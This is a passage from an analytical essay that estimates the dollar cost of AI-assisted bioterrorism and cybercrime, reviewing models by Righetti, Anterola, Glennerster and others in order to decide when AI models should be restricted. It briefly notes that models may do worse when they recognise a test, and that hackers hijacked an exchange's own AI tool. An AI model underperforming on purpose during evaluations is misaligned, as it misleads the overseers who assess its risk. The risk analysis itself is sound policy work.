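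The figures for illness are the least certain. Cutler and Summers assume that anxiety or depression reduces the value of a year of life by a fifth, and they price a healthy year at $100,000. At the $611,000 that HHS uses, a single year of anxiety and depression across the population would cost $9.7 trillion, more than the output lost over a decade. Their total excludes the cost of lost schooling.

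The International Monetary Fund estimated that COVID-19 would reduce world output by $13.8 trillion by 2024, compared with pre-pandemic forecasts. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) cites this figure, which covers only output, alongside a World Bank estimate that school closures will cost children $10 trillion to $17 trillion in future earnings. The paper also uses an estimate of 21.3 million deaths. At the worldwide VSL it adopts, $1.3 million per death, the loss from those deaths is $28 trillion, about twice the lost output.

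### Counting the same loss twice

Adding lost output to deaths priced at the value of a statistical life (VSL) counts some of the loss twice. The VSL already covers the earnings that victims would have spent on themselves, and lost output includes those earnings too, because the victims stop producing when they die. Subtracting this spending from lost output removes the overlap. The taxes victims would have paid and the support they would have given relatives can stay in, since a VSL mostly leaves out losses to other people.

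Cutler and Summers don't describe any adjustment for this overlap, but it would have made little difference. If each of the 625,000 people who died would have produced $65,000 a year for ten years, their lost output would be about $0.4 trillion, or 5% of the $7.6 trillion. The true overlap is smaller because many of them had retired. COVID-19 hurt the economy mainly by keeping people at home. In a pandemic that killed a tenth of all workers, much more of the lost output would be the victims' own, and adding the two figures would seriously overstate the cost.

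Glennerster and colleagues corrected for a cruder form of double counting. Some studies of past epidemics had already included the value of lives in their economic losses, so the three economists subtracted it before adding their own price for deaths. They also left long-term falls in wages out of lost output because they counted those falls as lost schooling.

### Average losses from natural pandemics

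The $16 trillion is the cost of one pandemic, but calculating B requires an average over years with and without one. *Pandemic Risk*, by Fan, Jamison and Summers, estimates that influenza pandemics cost the world an average of $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of global income. This includes deaths and lost income but not lost schooling. Their 2016 working paper, *The Inclusive Cost of Pandemic Influenza Risk*, found that lost income makes up about 40% of the cost of a moderately severe pandemic but only 12% of the cost of a severe one.

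Glennerster and colleagues cover every kind of pathogen. They take the relative frequency of small and large epidemics from records going back to 1600, and the overall frequency from the past 20 years, which gives about a 1% chance per year of a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19. To predict lost output, they fit a curve to five epidemics:

yearly output loss (% of world GDP) = 2.09 × i^0.46

where i is the number of deaths per 1,000 people per year. Ten times as many deaths therefore raise the output loss only about threefold. Five epidemics are not much to fit a curve to, and COVID-19 cost more output per year than the 1918 flu, which killed a larger share of the population. For lost schooling, they assume 72 cents for every dollar of lost output, the ratio for COVID-19.

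| Estimate | Covers | Deaths | Illness | Output | Schooling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutler and Summers | COVID-19, US | $4.4 trillion | $4.2 trillion | $7.6 trillion | not counted | $16 trillion |
| International Monetary Fund | COVID-19, world | not counted | not counted | $13.8 trillion | not counted | $13.8 trillion |
| Fan and colleagues | Influenza, world, per year | about 85% | not counted | about 15% | not counted | $500 billion |
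| Glennerster and colleagues | All pandemics, world, per year | $519 billion | not counted | $112 billion | $81 billion | $712 billion |

The $712 billion is a constant yearly sum that is worth as much today as a stream of expected losses that grows by 1.6% a year, when future losses are discounted at 4%. The expected loss in the base year, 2021, is about $427 billion, and the expected number of deaths is about 240,000. If the discount rate is 2% instead, the constant sum rises to $2.1 trillion, even though pandemics are no more likely or deadly. The base-year figure is the better guide for an AI decision, because B covers only the few years until someone corrects the mistake.

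The number of deaths is much more uncertain than the economic losses. A more recent review by Glennerster, Che and colleagues, *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, cites one model with an average of 720,000 deaths a year from influenza and another with 2.5 million a year from respiratory diseases, which are three to ten times the 240,000 above. The total cost depends about as much on the price per death. The 240,000 deaths alone would cost $3.4 trillion a year at the US Department of Transportation's VSL of $14.2 million, compared with about $310 billion at $1.3 million each.

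### Righetti's model

To use figures like these in a decision about an AI model, someone has to estimate how much the model changes the chance of a pandemic. The most complete attempt is Righetti (2025), *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the research organization GovAI. It covers only attacks in which an individual or a very small group deliberately causes an epidemic with a virus. Attacks by governments or larger groups, and attacks with toxins or bacteria such as anthrax, would need separate risk models.

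The model has six parameters. Four of them differ between people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else with the means to try. In the table, the number after an arrow is Righetti's estimate for a world with the AI capability.

| Parameter | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
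| L: share able to do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O: share who would get past the other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| R: people who would try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Righetti's tables label O as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the totals are correct only if O is the share who would succeed. The remaining parameters are the same for everyone. Righetti estimates a 20% chance (E) that an attack becomes an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people, and 2.5 million deaths (D) if it does.

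Multiplying A, L and O for the biologists gives about 20,000 people who could carry out an attack. If 0.3 per million of them try each year, the chance of an attempt from this group is 0.6% a year. Adding the other two groups raises this to 0.8%, and multiplying by E, which is one fifth, gives a yearly epidemic risk of 0.16%. With the AI capability, the same steps give a risk of 1.1%. Righetti's simulations, which draw each parameter from a range, give similar medians of 0.15% and 1.05%.

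Righetti defines this hypothetical capability by two test results. In a controlled trial, AI would have to raise the share of science graduates who can do the laboratory work by 10 percentage points, and a panel of security experts would have to rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. A further scenario adds an AI system that helps find more dangerous viruses, which raises E to 30% and D to 10 million.

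| | No AI capability | Laboratory and planning help | Help with finding viruses as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) | 1.3% (0.17% to 14.6%) |
| Deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) | 52,000 (4,000 to 985,000) |
| Added deaths per year | | 12,000 | 50,000 |
| Added cost at $8.75 million per death | | about $100 billion | about $440 billion |

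The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals. Righetti's dollar ranges are $10 billion to $1 trillion for the $100 billion estimate and $44 billion to $4 trillion for the $440 billion one. The yearly deaths are medians of the simulations, so they are lower than the averages would be. For example, multiplying 1.05% by 2.5 million gives 26,000 deaths, while the median is 14,000.

The extra $340 billion in the last column comes almost entirely from deadlier epidemics, because the chance of an epidemic barely rises. B therefore depends more on whether a model can help find worse viruses than on whether it makes an epidemic slightly more likely.

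### How much of the increase a test could show

The trial would measure only one number in the model, the share of science graduates who can do the laboratory work. Changing that number alone from 1% to 11% raises the yearly epidemic risk from about 0.16% to 0.47%. This increase is only a third of the full increase.

The rest comes from Righetti's judgments about what else would change. A system that helps graduates this much would probably help biologists and laypeople too. Righetti also assumes that twice as many graduates and laypeople would try if they knew AI had improved their chances. Without that assumption, the added risk falls by almost half.

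The assumption is plausible, because people are more likely to attempt something that might work. But no laboratory trial can test it, and it matters most when AI is also making people more capable. A company could therefore run a perfect trial, get the result that Righetti describes, and still be unsure of the added harm by a factor of three. It would learn more about p, the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, than about B.

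AI also changes who the likely attackers are. Multiplying the central values attributes about three quarters of the attempts by capable people to biologists if AI is unavailable, and 60% to graduates if it is available. Safeguards aimed only at suspicious experts would then miss most of the risk.

### Turning the deaths into dollars

The $100 billion comes from multiplying 12,000 deaths by $8.75 million per death. In the appendix, Righetti starts from about $7 million in 2020, the middle of the range that most federal agencies used according to FEMA guidance, and adds inflation. The $8.75 million is therefore Righetti's own update, not an official FEMA value.

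The appendix uses inconsistent values per death. One heading gives $3 million, and a table marks that figure as preferred. The text gives the product of 2.5 million deaths and the VSL as $9 trillion, although at $8.75 million per death it is about $22 trillion. These inconsistencies look like remnants of an earlier draft. Using $3 million per death instead of $8.75 million lowers the added cost from $105 billion to $36 billion a year. The added cost is $16 billion at the $1.3 million that Glennerster and colleagues use, and $170 billion at the Department of Transportation's value.

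The headline figure of $105 billion a year covers deaths only. Appendix 2.8 uses the work of Glennerster and colleagues to add $0.57 million of lost output for each death. That is 6.5% of the VSL, so it adds about $7 billion a year. Lost schooling, at the COVID-19 ratio, would add another $5 billion.

Losses on the curve grow more slowly than deaths, so a fixed amount per death fits it poorly. The curve implies about $4 million of lost output per death for a two-year epidemic that kills 100,000 people, and about $0.3 million for one that kills 10 million. The fixed $0.57 million is reasonable for the large epidemics that account for most of the expected deaths, but it badly understates the cost of a small one.

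Illness is the more important omission. Cutler and Summers estimate that lasting physical illness costs 59% as much as the deaths, and anxiety and depression 36% as much. If the proportions were the same for an AI-assisted epidemic, illness would add about $100 billion a year to Righetti's figure, nearly doubling it. The proportions could be very different, because some diseases kill most of the people they make seriously ill, while others leave many survivors with lasting damage. Still, 6.5% is too low an allowance for everything except deaths.

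Righetti also considers giving economic losses extra weight because pandemics tend to hit poor countries harder. Rough estimates in the appendix suggest multiplying those losses by about 1.25, which would add less than $2 billion a year. The headline result does not include this adjustment.

### What the reviewers estimated

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events, reviewed a draft and gave their own estimates in March and April 2025. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% without the AI capability to 0.6% with laboratory and planning help. Their median estimate of deaths rose from 2,000 a year (90% interval 100 to 68,000) to 8,000 (550 to 250,000). Righetti calls these results similar to the model's, though somewhat lower for some outputs.

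The estimates of total deaths are similar, but a designation decision depends on how many deaths the capability adds. The reviewers' medians imply 6,000 added deaths a year, half of Righetti's 12,000. The medians for the six experts alone are 5,000 deaths a year without the capability and 7,000 with it, which implies that AI adds only 2,000. At $8.75 million each, these deaths come to $17.5 billion a year, a sixth of Righetti's figure. Subtracting medians only roughly estimates the typical expert's view of the difference, but the gap between the experts and Righetti is too large to ignore. The experts think bioterrorism without AI is more dangerous than Righetti does, and that AI increases the danger less.

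Once AI can also help to find dangerous viruses, the experts' median estimate becomes the higher of the two, at 68,000 deaths a year compared with Righetti's 52,000.

Several reviewers' comments help explain the lower estimates. One did not believe AI could solve the technical problems for a lone attacker, and another expected the cost of equipment and supplies to limit the increase. Three thought it too speculative to assume that more people would try. By contrast, one reviewer expected AI to have an even stronger effect than other people do. For some parameters, two reviewers' 90% intervals did not overlap.

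The reviewers read Righetti's numbers and reasoning before giving their own estimates, so their agreement with Righetti is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants in a larger survey by the Forecasting Research Institute had not seen Righetti's numbers or reasoning. On the closest comparable question, they put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to about 2% with AI. Righetti suspects their baseline is higher partly because it includes laboratory accidents.

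### Added harm, before safeguards

Righetti counts only the harm that AI would add, and so subtracts the 2,000 deaths a year that would happen anyway and focuses on lone attackers without much expertise. Several sources that Righetti reviews conclude that skilled individuals and moderately funded groups may already be able to carry out such an attack, so AI would add less to the danger from them.

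The right baseline changes over time. In the trial that Righetti describes, the comparison group has the internet and AI systems roughly as good as the best of 2023. A company deciding about a new model today should compare it with the models already on the market, and the harm added by one more model could be well below $100 billion a year even if AI as a whole has done that much damage.

Righetti's estimates also assume no safeguards, because they are meant to show what safeguards would be worth. The $105 billion is therefore the yearly harm from an unrestricted model. If the mistake lasts two and a half years and safeguards stop 80% of the harm, as in the invented example, restriction averts 12,000 × 2.5 × 0.8, or 24,000 expected deaths, and B is $210 billion. If the model already has some safeguards, B should include only the harm that further safeguards would prevent.

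12,000 deaths a year is about 5% of the 240,000 that natural pandemics cause on average in the model by Glennerster and colleagues. Righetti thinks a risk of this size "demands action, but not overreaction", and recommends targeted measures such as filters that block dangerous requests. Even $210 billion doesn't justify every possible restriction, because if a filter stops most of the harm, a complete ban on the model would prevent little more.

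### The case against a biological threshold in numbers

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues applied the same kind of multiplication to biological attacks and decided not to set a numerical threshold, mainly because they lacked data. Analysts can check their estimates for cyberattacks against breach reports and realistic tests. But there have been effectively no sophisticated modern biological attacks, nobody has observed one succeed from start to finish, and the death toll is hypothetical. Careful interviews can improve experts' guesses, but analysts have no outcomes to compare them with.

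They also couldn't find a test that leaves room for models to improve, that several organizations accept, and that covers the whole process. The closest are trials by the AI company Anthropic that measure how much better people do with a model's help. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the factor of two that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the differences could be noise. Models may also do worse when they recognize a test.

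Anterola and colleagues would like a threshold that applies when simulations show that AI multiplies an attacker's chance of success by some factor chosen in advance, such as two. AI would have to help with the stages that stop most attackers today, because help with stages that are already easy changes little. They warn that new tools are weakening the remaining barriers, so a model that looks safe because of those barriers may not stay safe.

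The threshold is measured in casualties rather than dollars because using a value of a statistical life (VSL) would add another disputable number, and because California's SB 53 already has a limit in deaths. But the threshold is aimed at mass-casualty attacks, while the law also covers incidents with just over 50 deaths, so a model could stay below the threshold and still pose a risk that the law calls catastrophic.

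The lack of data is a good reason not to impose a common number that outside auditors would have to enforce. But a company should still make its own estimate, because it has to make decisions about its models anyway. For example, Anthropic has treated its lower biological threshold as crossed since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having High biological capability without definitive evidence.

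A company can also put off choosing a VSL by first calculating the cost per death averted. Suppose restricting the model costs $1 billion and there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. With Righetti's figures, restriction averts 5% of 24,000 deaths, or 1,200, at about $830,000 each. That is worth paying even at the worldwide VSL of $1.3 million. With the experts' 2,000 added deaths a year, restriction averts only 200 deaths, at $5 million each, and the company has to decide whether to use a worldwide or an American VSL.

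## Estimating the cost of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cyberattacks happen every day and mostly cause financial losses rather than deaths, so analysts have much more evidence to work with than they do for pandemics. They can start with the current cost of cybercrime and estimate how much AI would add. But published estimates of the current cost range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year.

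### What cybercrime costs now

In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) reviewed 27 estimates, including 20 they had to construct from other people's data. They put worldwide cybercrime damages at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. This figure covers both attacks on computers and online fraud, partly because criminals often use stolen data to commit fraud.

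| Component | Source | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Money that individuals lose | Survey of about 10,000 US adults, scaled up to the world | $200 billion |
| Money that organizations lose, plus repairs | Survey of 2,180 UK businesses, scaled up to the world | $200 billion |
| Prevention | Half of worldwide spending on cybersecurity | $100 billion |

In the UK survey, 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the past year, and 16% of those had suffered some harm. Their worst incident cost them £8,260 on average, or about $726 per business when counting those that lost nothing. Lukosiute and colleagues multiply this by 3 to allow for other incidents in the same year, by 1.4 million businesses, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to scale from the British economy to the world's. The product is nearly $180 billion, which they round up to $200 billion.

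The factor of 3 is a guess. Businesses that noticed any attacks had about 20 a year, so the factor could be anywhere from 1 to 20, which would put the total for businesses between $60 billion and $1.2 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues think the low end is more realistic because the worst incident probably accounts for much of the year's cost.

The estimate for individuals is also fragile. The US survey asked about six kinds of crime, which cost the average adult $49 a year. More than three quarters of that is bank and card fraud, which about 1% of respondents reported. The answers of roughly 100 people therefore determine most of a worldwide figure, and some of them may have got their money back later.

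To include other crimes, Lukosiute and colleagues divide the losses from the six kinds by 30%, because those kinds made up 30% of incidents in complaints to the FBI. They also give a more recent share of 14% and accept that the share of money lost may be a better measure than the share of incidents. Dividing by 14% would raise individual losses to about $440 billion and the worldwide total to about $740 billion.

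The $500 billion estimate excludes stolen trade secrets, damaged reputations, lost trust in online services, harm to national security and victims' distress. It also excludes deaths, such as those that might follow an attack on a hospital. Lukosiute and colleagues think the harms they left out may well be larger than the ones they counted.

### Why other totals are so different

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion in losses for 2024, as reported by victims, mostly American, in nearly 860,000 complaints. The figure excludes most repair costs and all spending on prevention. If 10% of victims complain and losses are proportional to GDP, which is about 3.8 times as large worldwide as in the US, the worldwide equivalent is $16.6 billion × 10 × 3.8, or about $630 billion. If 90% complain, it is $70 billion. A former head of the centre put the share at 10% to 12%, but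 people who lose a lot are probably more likely to complain, so multiplying by 10 probably gives too high a total.

At the other extreme, the security company eSentire puts the cost of cybercrime in 2024 at $9.5 trillion, with no published method. Security companies benefit from publicity about how much cybercrime costs.

The research organization RAND published its methods in 2018, along with three totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two are estimates of how much attackers could destroy and don't account for how often they attack. The $10.1 trillion even includes assets that no hacker could damage, such as a cornfield (RAND's own example). To get the $22.5 trillion, which is about 22% of world GDP, RAND took about 900 incidents serious enough to enter a database and assumed that every business in the same industry loses a similar share of its revenue. RAND's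 figures may help with planning for the worst case, but they are not estimates of what cybercrime costs in a normal year.

### Small percentages of a large number

If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, AI has to increase it by 0.2% to add $1 billion, by 2% to add $10 billion, and by 20% to add $100 billion. These percentages depend on the baseline, which is uncertain. Adding $100 billion takes a 10% increase if the true baseline is $1 trillion and a 100% increase if it is $100 billion. The figures also hold only if spending on prevention rises as fast as crime does. If prevention spending stays the same, a 20% increase in the other costs adds $80 billion.

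Nobody could detect such an increase in the totals, because even $100 billion is small compared with the uncertainty in the baseline. A company therefore can't release a model, watch the crime figures, and designate the model if the figures rise. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest watching for more specific signs, such as AI-written code in malware, and having a standing panel of experts judge whether AI has increased a given type of crime by, say, 20%.

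A limit of $1 billion a year looks far too low. If cybercrime grows in line with the world economy, 3% growth adds $15 billion a year without any new technology. Faster internet connections, better translation software and instant bank transfers have presumably each increased cybercrime by more than 0.2%, which is equivalent to the $1 billion limit, and hardly anyone thinks companies should have withheld them.

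This is a good objection to using a fixed amount of added harm as the trigger for restrictions, but not to comparing the harm a restriction averts, B, with its cost, C. A low limit does damage only when crossing it triggers an expensive response. For example, withholding translation software to prevent $1 billion of fraud would cost far more than $1 billion. But a $50 million filter on an AI model is worth having if it prevents $1 billion of fraud, even though nobody would notice the difference in the worldwide total.

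### Is stolen money a loss to society?

More than half of the $500 billion is money that criminals took from their victims, including nearly all of the $200 billion that individuals lose and about $75 billion of the business losses. Lukosiute and colleagues count it in full. But theft transfers money to the thief rather than destroying it, so society arguably loses only what people spend on committing crimes, preventing them and cleaning up afterwards. The economist Gordon Tullock made this argument in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967).

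Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) gives a reason to count the stolen money anyway. If anyone can become a thief, people will keep doing so until theft pays no better than other work. The amount they steal then roughly equals the value of the time and equipment they use, which they could have put into productive work. AI weakens this argument, at least for a while, because it lets criminals steal the same amount with less effort.

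A simpler reason to count stolen money as a loss is that thieves have no right to it, so their gain shouldn't cancel out the victim's loss. This seems right for a designation decision, since the point of restricting a dangerous model is to protect potential victims. Leaving out the stolen money would reduce the baseline to about $225 billion, and a 20% increase would then add $45 billion instead of $100 billion. An analyst who leaves it out should also leave transfers out of C, because if customers of a restricted model switch to a rival, the rival gains much of what the developer loses.

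The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 is a useful test case. If the full amount counts as a loss, it equals about 3% of a year's business losses worldwide. If the theft counts as a transfer, its only costs to society are the hackers' effort, the investigation and the extra security that follows. But the FBI blamed North Korea, according to *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (The Record, 2026). Few people outside North Korea would say its government's gain makes up for the victims' loss. If the money pays for weapons, the harm could exceed the amount stolen.

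It is also unclear how much of the theft to attribute to AI. The hackers hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argued in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026) that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If the hackers could have carried out the theft without the tool, AI's share of the $6.3 billion is close to zero.

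### A model of AI-assisted cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues declined to set a numerical threshold for biological attacks, but they did estimate the harm from cyberattacks. They estimate that cyberattacks would cause an additional $67.9 billion of harm a year if the public had access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026 with unusually strong hacking abilities.

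They divide cybercrime into ten types and, for each one, multiply the extra attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success.

For example, they assume that criminals already make 80 million attempts a year to take over people's accounts, and that AI adds 20% more, or 16 million. If 12% of the extra attempts succeed and each success costs $10,000, the added harm is 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion. The table combines the ten types into three groups.

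| Type of attack | Harm without AI | Added harm | Share of added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common low-skill crime | $260 billion | $49.7 billion | 73% |
| Organized attacks on large companies | $150 billion | $18.0 billion | 27% |
| The most advanced attacks, including on infrastructure | $90 billion | $0.25 billion | under 1% |

The 73% is mostly an assumption, because Anterola and colleagues chose the inputs so that the harm without AI would add up to the $500 billion from Lukosiute and colleagues. They acknowledge that other choices would have divided that total differently. The $500 billion also includes $100 billion of spending on prevention, which they treat as if successful attacks had caused it.

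The estimate may also leave out a large part of the harm. It assumes that AI raises the chance of success for the first two groups, for instance from 10% to 12% for account theft, but it applies the higher rate only to the extra attempts. Existing criminals would presumably use the AI too. If their success rates rose by the same amount, the added harm would increase by another $96.5 billion, to about $164 billion.

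#### What the test score changes

Anterola and colleagues propose stronger safeguards for any model that can complete a simulated attack on a company network. Mythos Preview did this in 6 of 10 attempts, and they use 60% as its success rate against large companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10, which lowers the estimated total added harm to $55.9 billion. For a model that never completes the simulated attack, the estimate is still $49.9 billion.

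The test therefore measures a capability that accounts for only about a quarter of the estimated harm. Anterola and colleagues say their proposal doesn't depend on the dollar figures, since the first complete attack is an important change in itself. But the figures do matter for B. If older models already on the market help low-skill criminals as much as a new model does, restricting the new model averts at most the remaining $18 billion a year.

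#### Better defence

Defenders can also use AI to find and fix weaknesses or spot fraud. The $67.9 billion doesn't account for this, although Anterola and colleagues believe that AI defences are most mature against common low-skill crime, where they estimate the most harm. If better defence cancels 25% of the added low-skill crime, the total falls to $55.5 billion. It falls to $43.1 billion at 50% and $30.7 billion at 75%, and about $18 billion remains even if defenders cancel all of it. Restrictions that keep a model from defenders would lose some of this benefit, and that loss belongs in C.

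#### Who gets access

How a company releases the model makes a much bigger difference. Anterola and colleagues assume that publishing the weights would cause twice as much harm as giving the public access through the company's servers, because users could copy the model and remove its safeguards. They also estimate the harm if the company adds safety filters, admits only vetted customers, or keeps the model for its own staff.

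| Release | If cybercrime costs $100 billion | If it costs $500 billion | If it costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public access | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
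| Company staff only | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

Safety filters therefore prevent 42% of the harm, and vetting customers prevents more than 99%. If the company would otherwise take a year to correct its mistake, B is about $29 billion for filters and $68 billion for vetting.

Anterola and colleagues assume that with vetted access, low-skill criminals would have 0.1% of the exposure they have with public access, while the most advanced attackers would have 9% because they can pose as legitimate customers. These percentages are guesses with no data behind them. Anterola and colleagues recommend treating the results as targets for an audit. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a company's safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level, and the company would have to show that they do. Nobody has shown that any existing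 safeguards achieve this.

### Two estimates of the same success rate

Anterola and colleagues also calculate the success rate against large companies by dividing an attack into stages, estimating the chance of getting through each one, and multiplying. This gives 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% from the simulated attacks. They describe the gap as an open question and don't use the lower figure in their total. Using it would reduce the added harm from attacks on large companies from $18 billion to $2.5 billion, and the total to about $52 billion.

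Neither figure is a good guide to real attacks. Six successes in only ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. A practice network also differs from a real company, where security staff may notice an intruder. The 8.4% figure uses estimates for a different kind of attack, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. Both figures also fit poorly with the 50% success rate that Anterola and colleagues assume for attackers without AI. A rate of 8.4% would mean that attackers with AI succeed far less often than attackers without it.

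The ransomware estimates come from the research organization SaferAI, whose approach relies more on outside experts. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built risk models for nine kinds of attack. Each model has four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. For a world without AI, they estimated these factors from threat reports, past cases and expert reviews.

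Murray and colleagues then estimated how each factor would change as AI systems got better at two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. For one of the nine attacks, they ran a Delphi study, in which nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. To cover all nine attacks, they had language models play the experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. Finally, they ran simulations that drew each factor from its range of estimates to get a range for the total harm.

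In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time increased the expected harm. It rose further if AI could solve every task in both sets. AI is already close to this on Cybench, where the best systems solve about 93% of the tasks, according to Anterola and colleagues.

In the SaferAI results, Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern of AI helping either less or more capable attackers, which gives little support to the idea that AI mainly helps low-skill criminals. All four factors contributed to the increase, including the damage per successful attack, which Anterola and colleagues hold fixed.

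Where Murray and colleagues could compare language models' estimates with those of human experts, the language models predicted less added harm, and the gap grew as the tasks got harder. The language models were also more confident. If the human experts are right, the other eight risk models probably understate the effect of AI. But the human experts disagreed widely with each other, especially about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, none of which has a natural upper limit. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. Their work is more useful for showing which factor two experts disagree about when they reach different totals.

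### The cost of one very large attack

The most expensive cyberattack so far was probably NotPetya, a computer worm that Russia released against Ukraine in 2017 and that spread to companies around the world. A worm is malicious software that spreads between computers by itself. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that NotPetya cost about $10 billion and that WannaCry, another worm from the same year, cost $1 billion to $4 billion.

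Even the NotPetya figure is uncertain. The best study they found counted $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies outside Ukraine and $7.3 billion at businesses further down their supply chains. These losses total about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars. Including governments and Ukrainian victims would raise the total to about $17 billion. However, some customers bought from rivals instead, and the rivals' gains offset part of the loss. A cruder calculation, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about the damage to the country's GDP, gives only $2.6 billion worldwide.

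Both worms could have done much more damage. A researcher found a way to stop WannaCry after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had designed it to hit Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think that worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion in 2017. In 2019, the insurance market Lloyd's of London estimated similar costs for three worm scenarios, between $85 billion and $193 billion. Security has improved since then, so Halstead and Righetti use about $150 billion as a rough upper limit for a worm today.

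Lloyd's published a much larger scenario in 2023, in which an attack on a major payments system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. That total is seven times the yearly cost of all cybercrime. Including the scenario in B requires a probability. If the chance is 1 in 100 per year, the expected loss is $35 billion a year, and if it is 1 in 1,000, $3.5 billion. Only the probability added by AI would count towards B. For losses this rare, the estimate depends heavily on the tail exponent, which describes how quickly larger losses become less likely.

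#### Worms

To estimate probabilities for worms, Halstead and Righetti gave a small group of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters a hypothetical scenario. In it, the developer has published the model's weights without safeguards, and AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop the powerful tools that a major worm needs. In the resulting risk model, the expected damage from the first major worm rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

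When respondents estimated the overall risk directly, the median chance of a worm that costs at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled. The expected damage from all worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. Only 17 to 21 people took part in each round.

The median forecast for when AI would reach this level was 2031 among the experts and 2029 among the forecasters. Both groups answered before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late, and they find it hard to rule out that a model as capable as Mythos would already qualify if it had no safeguards.

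The added harm might not last long. Halstead and Righetti expect AI to increase the risk most in the first weeks and months, before users have installed fixes for the weaknesses that AI finds. After 6 to 12 months, defenders may start to benefit as software tested with AI replaces older software. They therefore suggest that developers consider the costs only over about that period. If the added harm is $5 billion a year, lasts nine months, and safeguards prevent 80% of it, B is $3 billion. The same type of calculation gave a much larger B, $210 billion, for Righetti's estimate of biological attacks, mostly because the yearly harm was higher.

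#### The power grid

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (2026) covers another way to reach $100 billion in damage. An attack would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week, which works out at about $140 per person per day. Such an outage would cause around 10,000 times as much disruption as any past cyberattack on a power grid.

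Halstead and Righetti identify one main obstacle to creating worms, developing powerful hacking tools, and a company can test whether its model helps with that. The grid report finds no single technical obstacle. An attacker would need many different abilities and have to coordinate attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. An AI system that let low-skilled people do all this would probably create worse dangers elsewhere. The most capable states may already be able to do this, but they have reason to fear retaliation.

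GovAI concludes that a grid attack causing $100 billion in damage is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed around that scenario. An attack causing $10 billion in damage looks much easier to carry out and may be a more useful threshold.

### Yearly totals and single incidents

The $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53 applies to a single incident, while most of the cyber estimates are yearly totals. Suppose, for example, that one model would lead to 100,000 extra thefts a year of $100,000 each. It would add $10 billion in harm a year, but each theft would be far below the threshold. Suppose a second model would create a 0.5% chance per year of a $20 billion attack. It would add an expected $100 million in harm a year, but the attack would be 20 times the threshold.

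If the same restriction would work equally well on both models, it would prevent 100 times as much expected harm from the first as from the second. Yet only the second creates a risk of the size the law describes, so calling both "billion-dollar risks" hides the difference between them.

Lawmakers have reasons to focus on large incidents. Banks, insurers and the police deal with small thefts every day, whereas a single huge attack could bankrupt companies and shut down essential services at once. It is also easier to show that a model contributed to one disaster than to a 2% rise in fraud. By contrast, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" as a systemic risk without requiring a single catastrophic event, and Lukosiute and colleagues think this could cover a large increase in smaller attacks.

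A company needs both calculations. For B, it should add up the expected harm from incidents of every size. For a limit like California's, it should estimate the chance that any one incident causes more than $1 billion in harm.

The inputs that Anterola and colleagues chose show that the $67.9 billion has little to do with that limit. A successful attack costs more than $1 billion in only two of their ten attack types. Those two types contribute less than $10 million to the added harm and imply about a 0.26% chance per year that AI leads to an extra incident of that size.

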